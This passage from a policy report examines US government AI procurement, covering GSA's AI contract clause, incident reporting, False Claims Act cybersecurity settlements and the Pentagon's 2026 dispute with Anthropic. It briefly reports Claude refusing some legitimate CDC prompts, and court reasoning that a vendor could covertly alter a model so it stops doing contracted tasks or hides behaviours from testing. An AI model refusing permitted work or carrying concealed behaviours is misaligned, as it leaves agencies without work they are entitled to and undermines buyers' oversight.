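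### Three weeks of wrong advice

GSA's clause on harmful changes fits the chatbot best, because the update made its answers less truthful. But the vendor's seven days to give notice start only when it identifies the problem. If its engineers spotted the error on 4 March, the agency should hear by 11 March, and the chatbot would have misled people for ten days instead of 21. If the vendor never checked, the seven days start when the agency calls on 22 March, so notice is not due until 29 March, a week after the agency learned of the problem.

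The 72-hour duty probably doesn't apply to the wrong answers themselves, because the vendor owes only reasonable efforts on accuracy and can give bad advice for three weeks without violating the clause. But if the engineers knew on 4 March and nobody told the agency by 11 March, the missed notice could be a material violation. The vendor would then have 72 hours to report that violation, which it is unlikely to do if it had decided to keep quiet.

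A civilian agency's contract wouldn't include the Pentagon's clause. Even if the chatbot advised soldiers on military benefits, the contractor wouldn't have to report the update under that clause, because it would involve no break-in and no exposed defence information. If an intruder had instead altered the chatbot's reference documents on a covered system, causing the same wrong answers and the same harm to people who wrongly gave up on claiming, the contractor would have to report it within 72 hours of finding out. If it found out on 22 March, it would have to report by 25 March and preserve evidence until at least 23 June.

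In Europe, whether the incident had to be reported would depend on what the chatbot does. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether someone is eligible for essential benefits. A chatbot that uses a person's income to tell them whether they qualify would probably be on the list, while one that only explains the general rules might not be. The harm must also be serious. Losing a few weeks of a small payment may not count, but faulty advice that mainly affected disabled people could, because it might breach EU law against discrimination. If the agency and the vendor both learned of such an incident on 22 March, the report would be due by 6 April.

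None of these reports goes to the claimants. If 200 people a day asked about eligibility and the chatbot misled a tenth of them, about 420 people would have had wrong advice by 22 March. If the agency had kept the conversations, it could find the cases by reading all 4,200, which would take about 210 hours at three minutes each. It could write only to people who had logged in or left their details. Anonymous use protects people's privacy but prevents the agency from correcting its mistakes individually, though it could still post a notice on its website.

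### Whether the duties produce reports

The best evidence about reporting by contractors comes from the military, where the early record was poor. In 2014 the Senate Armed Services Committee published an inquiry into companies that moved troops and equipment for the US Transportation Command. It found that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into the contractors' systems at least 20 times in about a year, and that the command had known of only two of the intrusions. The committee blamed gaps in the reporting requirements and poor information sharing between government bodies.

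Those break-ins show how much a buyer can remain unaware of, even when the events are dramatic and both sides care about security. They happened before the Pentagon's current clause, which dates from 2013 and which the department broadened in 2015, so they aren't evidence that the clause fails. There seems to be no comparable count of incidents that contractors have left unreported since then. The number of reports alone can't show how many went unreported, because a rise could mean more attacks or more honest reporting.

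Agencies can also fail to make good use of the reports they receive. GAO found in 2022 that the Defense Department's system for recording cyber incidents often held incomplete information, and that the department couldn't always show it had told the right leaders about critical incidents. FEMA kept no written record of the fault its staff found in the damage-assessment model.

Reports are more useful when they reach other buyers of the same product. If a model update breaks one agency's chatbot, it has probably affected other agencies, but under the GSA clause the notice of a violation goes to one contracting officer. The US Chamber of Commerce made a related complaint about the proposed FAR rule, under which reports still appear to go to a separate contact at each agency instead of one central hub. GSA would be well placed to collect notices about AI, since it runs the contract vehicles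 and could warn every agency that had ordered the same model.

No government seems to have published a count of the AI incidents that vendors have reported to it as a customer. Public databases of AI incidents draw heavily on news coverage, so they mostly contain failures that journalists found out about. GSA's clause has been mandatory for less than seven weeks, so a lack of reports doesn't mean much yet. By late 2027, GSA could publish how many notices of harmful changes and violations it and its customer agencies had received. Vendors update their models often, and some updates make the models worse at particular tasks, so a total near zero would suggest that vendors were not checking for problems or not reporting them.

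## What happens to a vendor that breaks a condition

If the benefits agency learns from a log or a late notice that its vendor has broken a term of the contract, it can respond in several ways, from refusing an invoice to helping the Justice Department sue. Agencies have used all of these remedies against other kinds of contractors, but almost none of them over AI. Cybersecurity is probably the best guide to how AI clauses will fare, since similar clauses have been in federal cybersecurity contracts for 13 years.

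### From an unpaid invoice to a lawsuit

| Remedy | Who can use it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing payment or paying less | Contracting officer | Work that doesn't match the contract |
| Notice to cure | Contracting officer | A specific breach, and usually at least ten days for the vendor to fix it |
| Suspending use | The government, under GSA's AI clause | No proof of a breach |
| Termination for cause | Contracting officer | A breach the vendor hasn't fixed |
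| Poor performance record | Officials who manage the contract | A written rating, which the vendor can answer |
| Exclusion from new contracts | An agency's suspension and debarment official | Evidence of serious or persistent failure |
| False Claims Act suit | Justice Department or a private whistleblower | A knowingly false claim for payment |

The federal government's standard terms for commercial products let an agency demand that a vendor redo faulty work for free. If that isn't possible, the agency can ask for a lower price. These remedies work well for a shipment of faulty laptops but are harder to apply to an AI tool that reads claims and bills by use, because the agency may have paid several invoices before anyone notices that its recommendations have got worse.

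If the vendor ignores a notice to cure, the contracting officer can terminate for cause. The agency then owes nothing for work it hasn't accepted, and it can usually charge the vendor the extra cost of buying a replacement. The vendor can appeal, and if it wins, the law treats the termination as a "termination for convenience", so the agency pays for the work done.

An agency can end almost any federal contract for convenience, without alleging fault. A cautious contracting officer will often prefer to do this because it avoids a legal fight. But it leaves no record of a breach, so the next agency to consider the same vendor may never learn of the problem.

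An agency that orders through GSA's schedule can cancel its own order for cause, but only GSA can cancel the vendor's schedule contract. Until GSA does, other agencies can keep ordering under it.

The False Claims Act is the most expensive remedy for the vendor. Suppose a vendor billed $4 million in 12 monthly invoices while lying about its test results, and a court decides that the system was worth only $3 million. The government's loss is $1 million, which the act triples to $3 million. The act also adds a penalty of at least about $14,000 for each false invoice, or roughly $170,000 for all 12. Companies usually settle for less, often around double the estimated loss.

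### What GSA's AI clause adds

Under GSA's final clause, the government can suspend use of a language model at any time. It doesn't have to show a breach or wait for a cure period to end, so an agency that sees the claims reader go wrong can switch it off the same day.

How much suspension hurts the vendor depends on how the agency pays. A vendor that bills by use loses income at once, but one that sold a year of licences may already have been paid. An agency that wants suspension to cost the vendor something should state in its order that fees stop too.

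The clause also covers the cost of removing a system after a termination for cause, such as disconnecting it from the agency's records and moving the data. Will reports that GSA capped the vendor's liability for these costs at 25% of the affected order. On a $4 million order, the vendor would owe at most $1 million. If removal cost $1.5 million, the agency would pay the other $500,000.

A percentage cap gives little protection on a cheap order, which may still be expensive to undo. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of its products for $1. If those orders had included the clause, the cap would have been 25 cents.

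The cap on decommissioning costs was a concession to vendors. According to Crowell & Moring, the March draft made vendors liable for "reasonable decommissioning costs" with no cap and no chance to fix the problem first. The June draft added a cap and made vendors liable only if they had received specific written notice and failed to fix the problem. Both drafts limited this liability to breaches of the "unbiased AI principles", so a vendor that leaked claimants' files would not have owed decommissioning costs under either draft. According to Will, the final term is broader and applies after a termination for cause.

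### The few cases involving AI

There seems to be no public case of a US agency penalising a vendor for breaking an AI safety condition. GSA's clause is still very new, and few earlier contracts had such conditions. The best-known case of an AI company losing government work, Anthropic's exclusion in 2026, came from a dispute over limits the company had placed on the government's use of its models.

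The closest case to an enforced condition comes from Australia, where the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the IT system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in mid-2025, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed that it cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, the department posted a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI model.

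Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, reportedly just under A$98,000, or about 22% of the total. Neither side seems to have named the contract term behind the repayment. The department said the corrections didn't affect the report's recommendations, which would have made it hard to ask for a full refund.

Deloitte's repayment looks like the ordinary remedy for faulty work, and it didn't depend on any special rule about AI. The bad publicity probably hurt the company more than the refund did. The fault was easy to prove, because anyone can check whether a book exists. The claims reader's mistakes would be harder to prove, and outsiders would never see most of them.

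In 2024, Texas used consumer protection law against Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool that summarises patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination" rate below one in 100,000, which the state's attorney general argued was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to make clearer disclosures in a settlement that included no fine. The case shows that a vendor's published error rate can lead to legal action, whatever the contract says.

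### Contractors that graded themselves

Defense contractors that hold sensitive information must follow 110 security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. For most of the rule's history, the Pentagon took contractors' word that they did. Since late 2020 it has required many of them to report a score, which starts at 110 and drops by one, three or five points for each missing control, to a minimum of −203.

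Some of these scores were badly wrong. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142, meaning it had lost about four-fifths of the available points. MORSECORP didn't correct its entry until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The company admitted these facts.

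LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Alabama, gave itself a perfect score of 110, but government auditors then scored it at −170 (National Law Review, *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement*, 2026).

These are extreme cases, but less selective evidence also points to low compliance. The Pentagon's inspector general checked a small group of contractors in 2019 and found they hadn't consistently used basic protections such as strong passwords and multifactor authentication. In a 2022 survey of 300 contractors for CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, 87% scored below 70.

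More recent surveys suggest that contractors are more confident in their compliance but no better able to prove it. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two from August, one by CyberSheath and one by Kiteworks, which also sells compliance products.

### What the settlements were for

In 2021, the Justice Department announced an initiative to use the False Claims Act against contractors that misstate their cybersecurity. These are some of the main settlements.

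| Company and year | Amount | Alleged failure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresenting its compliance with security rules | Former employee |
| Penn State, 2024 | $1.25 million | Missing controls, and false dates for adding them | Former chief information officer of a university laboratory |
| MORSECORP, 2025 | $4.6 million | A false score, missing controls and an email host that didn't meet the rules | Whistleblower |
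| Raytheon and Nightwing, 2025 | $8.4 million | A non-compliant network with no security plan | Former director of engineering |
| Illumina, 2025 | $9.8 million | Selling gene-sequencing systems with security weaknesses | Former director of platform management |
| Georgia Tech, 2025 | $875,000 | No antivirus tools in a lab doing cyber-defence research | Two cybersecurity officials |
| LOGZONE, 2026 | $507,144 | Missing controls on two Navy contracts | Government audit |
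| ILC, 2026 | $13 million | Unsafe cloud storage and missing security plans | Former director of cybersecurity |

Most of these companies settled without admitting liability. Georgia Tech, for example, denied the allegations throughout, its spokesperson told CyberScoop.

Whistleblowers started seven of the eight cases. The act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, generally 15% to 25% if the Justice Department joins the case and 25% to 30% if it doesn't. ILC's former cybersecurity director, Philip Root, will receive $2.35 million (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*). Brian Markus received $2.61 million, or 29%, of the Aerojet settlement after the department declined to join.

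These people knew about the failures because they worked in security or engineering. Outsiders would have had little chance of noticing that a laptop had no antivirus software. SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* points out that a false certification can create liability even without an attack or breach.

These cases take years. Markus sued in 2015, and Aerojet settled in 2022, two days into the trial. Raytheon's alleged failures ended in 2021, four years before it paid. An AI vendor could replace its model many times in that time, so the lawsuit might concern a version that nobody can run any more.

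The Illumina case is the closest parallel to AI. Illumina allegedly sold government customers a product with built-in weaknesses and falsely claimed that it met security requirements, while the contractors in the other cases allegedly failed to protect their own systems. A vendor that sold the claims reader while hiding poor test results would be doing something similar to Illumina.

The amounts are modest for large companies. Aerojet had won billions of dollars in contracts, according to SC Media, so its $9 million settlement was less than 1% of that total. Honeywell Aerospace's $2 million settlement in September 2026 would make little difference to its finances. The government also does not seem to have barred any of these companies from new contracts over the failures.

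### Two checks that Washington dropped

In 2020 the Pentagon responded to unreliable self-scores by announcing a third-party certification programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Its second phase, which was due to start on 10 November 2026, would have required many contractors that hold sensitive information to pass an assessment by an approved private firm.

On 13 July, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended its third-party certification requirement. Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, told contracting officers to remove the requirement from solicitations and existing contracts.

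The department blamed the cost to small firms and a shortage of assessors. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, said there weren't enough assessors to do the work by November (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026). Two months earlier, experts had said the programme had only around 100 assessors and needed thousands (Host, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, 2026). The department had once estimated that over 76,000 companies would need this kind of certificate, renewed every three years. With 100 assessors, each would have to check more than 250 companies a year.

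Industry mostly seems to welcome the pause. Over half of the more than 1,100 responses to the department's request for comments supported it, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The respondents had a financial interest because they would have paid for the assessments, but some of their complaints were reasonable. Davies also argued that the programme relied too much on assessments at a single point in time, a weakness that would matter even more for AI systems that change every month.

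For now, the department relies on self-assessments and selected government audits. Contractors still have to protect the data, and a false score can lead to a lawsuit. In late October, the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term changes to the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

The White House had already dropped a lighter requirement in January 2026. Since 2022, OMB had required agencies to collect a form from software producers attesting that they followed secure development practices. OMB withdrew the requirement, arguing that it was burdensome and put compliance ahead of real security, though agencies may still ask for the form. There seems to be no public case of anyone paying a penalty for a false form, so it is hard to know whether the forms made software safer or only added paperwork.

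Both reversals happened before these checks had been in full use for long. An AI clause that relies on outside certification would face the same objections and would need assessors with rarer skills.

### Which AI duties could support a lawsuit

To win a False Claims Act case, the government or a whistleblower must prove that a claim for payment was false, that the company knew it, and that the falsehood mattered to the government's decision to pay. Knowing includes recklessness and deliberate ignorance, but an honest mistake isn't enough.

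Some AI duties fit this test well. If a vendor says it tested the claims reader on 5,000 cases when it tested 50, its own records will show that it lied. The same is true if it claims to have kept logs that it deleted, or if its engineers identified a harmful update and its managers decided not to send the seven-day notice.

It is much harder to prove that a vendor failed to make "reasonable efforts". GSA's clause requires the vendor to make such efforts to prioritise accuracy when designing, training and configuring the model. If its chatbot gives bad advice, the vendor can point to whatever testing it did. The other side would then have to show that no reasonable company would have considered that testing enough, and that the vendor knew this. Cybersecurity has a standard of 110 controls, but language models have no industry standard against which to compare the vendor's testing.

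Kyzer (2026) complains in *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved* that, even with those 110 controls, contractors still dispute what they have to protect and who should tell them. Terms such as "material change" and "government usage context" will probably take years to settle.

A vague duty can also give officials too much power, since the government can suspend a model without going to court. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reported a warning from Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology that an official could read "reasonable efforts" broadly to push a political agenda on vendors. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation feared that tests for "unsolicited ideological content" could become a pretext for refusing to work with a vendor. An official could therefore suspend a model overnight because it annoyed them, while a vendor whose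 model harmed a claimant with bad advice might face no penalty.

Agencies can reduce both problems by requiring vendors to make factual statements that are either true or false. The benefits agency's order could require the vendor to state every three months which versions it ran, what tests it did on each and when it reported harmful changes. These statements wouldn't prove that anyone did the work, and neither do the signed statements that the clause already requires vendors to collect from subcontractors. But a false statement is much easier to sue over than a lack of effort.

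Someone still has to discover that a statement is false, and at an AI company that will usually be an employee who has seen the test results. The employee also has to know that the company has obligations to the government. An employee of a model developer that only publishes its weights, or that is two companies removed from the agency, may not know which promises a reseller has made. Government audits would help, as they did with LOGZONE, but those auditors had a fixed checklist to score against.

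An agency can also ruin its own case by continuing to pay. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that if the government pays in full while knowing that a contractor has broken a requirement, this is strong evidence that the requirement didn't matter to payment. An agency that depends on a system may be tempted to keep paying anyway. FEMA kept its damage-assessment vendor for another 12 months after its staff found that the model confused types of dwelling, though there is no sign that this vendor broke its contract. If the benefits agency knew about missing tests but kept paying because it had a backlog of claims, the vendor's lawyers would cite the payments as evidence that the tests didn't matter.

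Agencies can avoid this while they continue to use the system by objecting in writing, withholding part of the payment or setting a deadline for repairs. They will do so more readily if there is another vendor they could switch to. ILC Dover has made spacesuits for NASA since the Apollo programme, and few companies could replace it quickly.

### Whether a few large settlements are enough

Enforcement can change behaviour even when it is rare. Say a company would spend $500,000 to meet a contract's security rules, and would pay $4.6 million, as MORSECORP did, if it were caught breaking them. It can expect to save money by complying if it thinks its chance of getting caught is above about 11%. With a settlement the size of LOGZONE's, it would have to be almost certain of getting caught for complying to save money. Getting caught also brings legal fees, years of distraction and the cost of fixing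 the problem anyway, which strengthen the case for complying.

Rewards for whistleblowers raise the odds of detection. Security managers at defence contractors can now read that a counterpart received a reward of over $2 million. Executives who know this have a good reason to listen when a security manager reports a problem.

Settlements also affect companies' buyers. The government treated Nightwing as liable for Raytheon's alleged failures because it had bought the business, and Mayer Brown (2026) advises buyers to check for such liabilities before a deal. Ingersoll Rand bought ILC Dover in June 2024 and says it learned of the problems after the purchase and had fixed them by October. That is probably the best example in these cases of a company correcting its behaviour quickly, although the account is the company's own and its motives aren't known.

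The Justice Department also gives credit to companies that admit violations. Aero Turbine, an Air Force contractor, and its private equity owner paid $1.75 million in 2025 and received credit for cooperating. An AI vendor that discovers it failed to give a required notice has some reason to report late instead of hiding the failure.

But LOGZONE's failures allegedly continued until March 2025, years after Aerojet's settlement and months after Penn State's. A small contractor may never have heard of those cases, or may have thought that nobody would check. Nobody seems to have measured whether contractors became more compliant as the settlements accumulated. The Pentagon could find out by auditing a random sample of contractors every year and publishing the scores, which would cost far less than certifying them all.

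The False Claims Act may be a weaker deterrent for AI vendors because damages depend on what the government paid. Triple damages on a $1 order are $3, plus a penalty for each false invoice. Vendors that offer agencies steep discounts to win their business therefore have less to lose than a defence contractor with the same number of users, at least until the discounts end.

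## Who has the bargaining power, and what it is used for

A vendor accepts a condition when losing the sale would cost it more than complying. Few public bodies buy enough AI to have this power over the largest AI companies. The US federal government does, and in 2026 it used its power over Anthropic to try to remove a safety condition.

### What a government's business is worth

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, or $100 million a year. Anthropic said in February 2026 that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so the deal would have provided less than 1% of its revenue and the company could afford to lose it.

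Anthropic could also lose customers other than the Pentagon. Contractors build Claude into products they sell to the government, and many use it in their own work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic expected a ban covering federal agencies and all defence contractors to cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That is at least 20 times what the Pentagon could have paid it directly in a year. Anthropic had a reason to make the harm look large, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate.

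The Pentagon's power over a large AI company comes more from how many other customers it can influence than from what it spends. The Pentagon is the government's biggest technology buyer, and its contract requirements can become de facto rules well beyond the military, as Axios pointed out.

GSA has less bargaining power. Some companies warned over the summer that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts, Will reported, and by September GSA had dropped most of the terms vendors objected to. It kept its limits on training with government data, which probably required little change from vendors, because the big AI companies already make similar promises to business customers. A public buyer is most likely to get a condition that the vendor already meets for other customers.

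### Cheap first years

The near-free deals of August 2025, including Google's at 47 cents per agency, weakened agencies' bargaining position. An agency that pays $1 or less has no payment worth withholding and little standing to ask for tests designed around its own work. When the vendor starts charging a normal price, the agency has to weigh that price against the cost of moving its staff to another product.

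Cheap trials can help buyers if they try several products and keep more than one. GSA offers several companies' models on USAi, so when the president ordered Claude dropped in February 2026, GSA could remove it the same day and still leave staff with the other models.

The military couldn't switch away from Claude so quickly. Claude was the first leading AI model on the government's classified networks, where it runs inside the Maven targeting system. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude. If Anthropic had told the military to stop using it, the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

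Models that anyone can download can partly reduce an agency's dependence on one provider. More than 230 companies argued in a July letter that such models protect users from being locked in. One of them, Nvidia, has an interest because it sells the chips that run these models, but the argument is sound because an agency that runs its own copy keeps it when a contract ends. Running a copy requires servers and skilled staff, which many agencies lack.

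### Cities and councils

A city that buys 2,000 AI licences at $30 a month each pays $720,000 a year, or about 0.005% of Anthropic's annualised sales in early 2026. A vendor that negotiated special terms with every such customer would spend a lot on lawyers, so it has good reason to offer only its standard terms.

City employees told Johnson and colleagues that they had to sign contracts before they could try some systems, which is consistent with cities having weak bargaining power. A city has more influence over a small company that needs its first few public customers, but that company often runs a larger company's model and can't change the larger company's terms.

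Nobody seems to have counted how often vendors accept, change or refuse the AI terms that American cities or British councils propose. Legal research suggests that public agencies bargain from a weak position. A paper presented at the Law and Technology Workshop found that AI contracts often fail to achieve their regulatory purpose, and attributed this to agencies' limited bargaining power, lack of information and reliance on generic templates.

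According to a review in Jotwell, the legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells argues that British public buyers are badly placed to police the AI they buy. Government policy gives them broad principles such as fairness and safety, which each buyer must turn into contract terms. A council would have to define a "fair" social care system while negotiating with a company that knows far more about the system. Britain has had some success using procurement for environmental goals, but a council can check the recycled content of paper much more easily than the fairness of a model.

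Buying together would give cities more bargaining power. A hundred cities like the one above would spend $72 million a year, not far below the yearly ceiling of Anthropic's Pentagon deal. The GovAI Coalition's template gives members common terms to ask for, but they still sign separately, so a vendor can refuse them one at a time.

### The limits Anthropic would not drop

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, the terms for military users were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

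These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military used Claude. The Pentagon worked under them for about two years. During that time, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

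Hegseth argued that Anthropic was trying to seize a veto over military operations. This objection is serious because voters didn't choose Anthropic and can't remove its executives if they dislike where the company draws the line. Officials also worried about losing access at a bad moment. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits.

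Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he said AI can do things that existing law wasn't written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its users intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it disagreed.

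I think the two limits should be treated separately. The limit on weapons is like a manufacturer's warning that a crane can't lift more than ten tonnes, and the Pentagon could in principle test it. The limit on surveillance depends more on a judgement that the law is out of date. Congress is better placed than a vendor to make that judgement, though a vendor can still decline to sell.

Vendors' safety measures can also get in the way of legitimate public work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result.

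### The order to stop using Claude

On 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California court's order, later noted that the second threat implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

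Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that needed to phase it out up to six months. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

GSA and the Office of Personnel Management cut off Claude that day, and the Treasury and the VA followed within days. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

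Thousands of staff may have lost an approved tool almost overnight, which could have been a useful test of whether a lack of approved tools leads to unapproved use. Their agencies could check network logs to see whether visits to Claude on personal accounts went up, but none seems to have published this.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

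| | District court, California | Appeals court, District of Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 law on national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Emergency ruling | Blocked the ban on 26 March | Declined to block the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Mostly for Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September |
| Meaning of "supply chain risk" | Anthropic doesn't fit the definition | A vendor can be a risk without bad motives |
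| Free speech claim | Upheld | Rejected |

Lin found that the government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. In it, the government warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. By the summer, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and neither side disputed that Anthropic couldn't access a model once the military had deployed it.

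The remaining reason was distrust, which the government had tied to Anthropic's statements in the press, so Lin ruled that it had punished the company for protected speech. She also found that it had denied Anthropic a fair process, but stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

The appeals court gave the Pentagon much more deference. According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing tasks the department thought the contract allowed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean skilfully controlling something, with or without ill intent.

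Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to cover people who subvert systems by deception, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, warns that the decision could turn ordinary licence terms into grounds for exclusion.

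The lawyers disagreed most sharply over whether the Pentagon needed to blacklist Anthropic. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), government lawyer Sharon Swingle said there was a real prospect of new "red lines" and that the department had to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a department that didn't trust Claude could stop buying it, and that Congress required officials to consider less intrusive steps first.

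I find Dunbar's argument more convincing. The Pentagon has reason to worry about what a vendor puts into a model before delivery, since testing can't rule out every hidden behaviour. But that worry applies to every AI vendor, and the Pentagon could have dealt with it by refusing to buy. Excluding a company for limits it stated openly also gives other vendors a reason to keep quiet about theirs, which would leave the military knowing less about the models it uses.

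Neither ruling is necessarily final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argues that the decision leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

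In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it. After the first emergency rulings, MeriTalk reported that contractors could still use Claude for other work and that other agencies could keep buying from Anthropic. The September decision doesn't appear to have changed that.

### What OpenAI accepted

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called "rushed". OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and tied the sensitive uses to existing law and Pentagon policy. Tillipman argues that this leaves the government to interpret the limits. Anthropic had wanted prohibitions it could enforce itself.

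After hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted OpenAI, Altman announced a new term on 2 March that bars "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman points out that "intentionally" could still allow the system to collect information about Americans incidentally.

OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It says the military can use the model only through the cloud, and that OpenAI keeps control of the safety filters and can check whether anyone crosses its limits. These controls could stop a prohibited use as it happens, which a contract can't do. But Hegseth's January memorandum also told the department to use models free from "usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses. The published terms don't make clear which side would prevail if a filter blocked something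 the Pentagon considers lawful.

GSA tried to bring the same policy to civilian agencies. Under its March draft, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), an AI system could not refuse to produce an output because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Vendors wouldn't have had to retrain their models to comply. The term could have helped a benefits agency if a filter had blocked questions about drug addiction, which a disability claim may well involve. But it would also have overridden a filter meant to stop the system from giving a suicidal claimant dangerous advice, if that filter counted as a discretionary policy. GSA dropped the broad licence behind this term in June.

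### "Unbiased AI principles"

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, "truth-seeking", says a model should be accurate and admit uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", says developers shouldn't build partisan judgements into a model's answers. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma that models must not favour, so a vendor could guess which answers officials would check first.

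OMB implemented the order in December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their buying policies, and they must write the principles into contracts for language models. They must also obtain basic information from vendors, such as an acceptable use policy and model documentation, and a way for users to report bad outputs. These last requirements are useful whatever one thinks of the order, because an agency can learn a lot about a claims reader from its documentation and from complaints about it.

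A government has a legitimate interest in the neutrality of the AI it buys. People who ask a chatbot about benefits shouldn't also get political opinions, and developers do make value judgements when they train models. But vendors can't tell what would satisfy the neutrality requirement. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, told GSA that contractors generally can't guarantee a model's neutrality. A reseller is even less able to, because it didn't train the model.

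GSA reduced the requirement in stages. It softened the penalty for breaking the principles in June, and the final clause no longer lists them.

Most of the truth-seeking principle remains, as a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty. The neutrality principle remains mainly as the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content".

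Tillipman welcomed the change and told Will that it reflected how unworkable the requirement was, technically and contractually. She added that GSA was limited in how much it could change while the order was in force. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology and two other groups had named the principles as one of their main concerns. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology now expects "significantly fewer harmful effects", but he thinks officials could still use the remaining wording to put political pressure on vendors.

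### Making rules through contracts

Tillipman calls this way of governing AI "regulation by contract". Its main advantage is speed. GSA went from a first draft to a mandatory clause in a little over seven months, while the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. A contract clause also doesn't need a vote in Congress, and it can apply to companies that no AI law covers. If a vendor builds better logs for the government, it may well offer them to its other customers.

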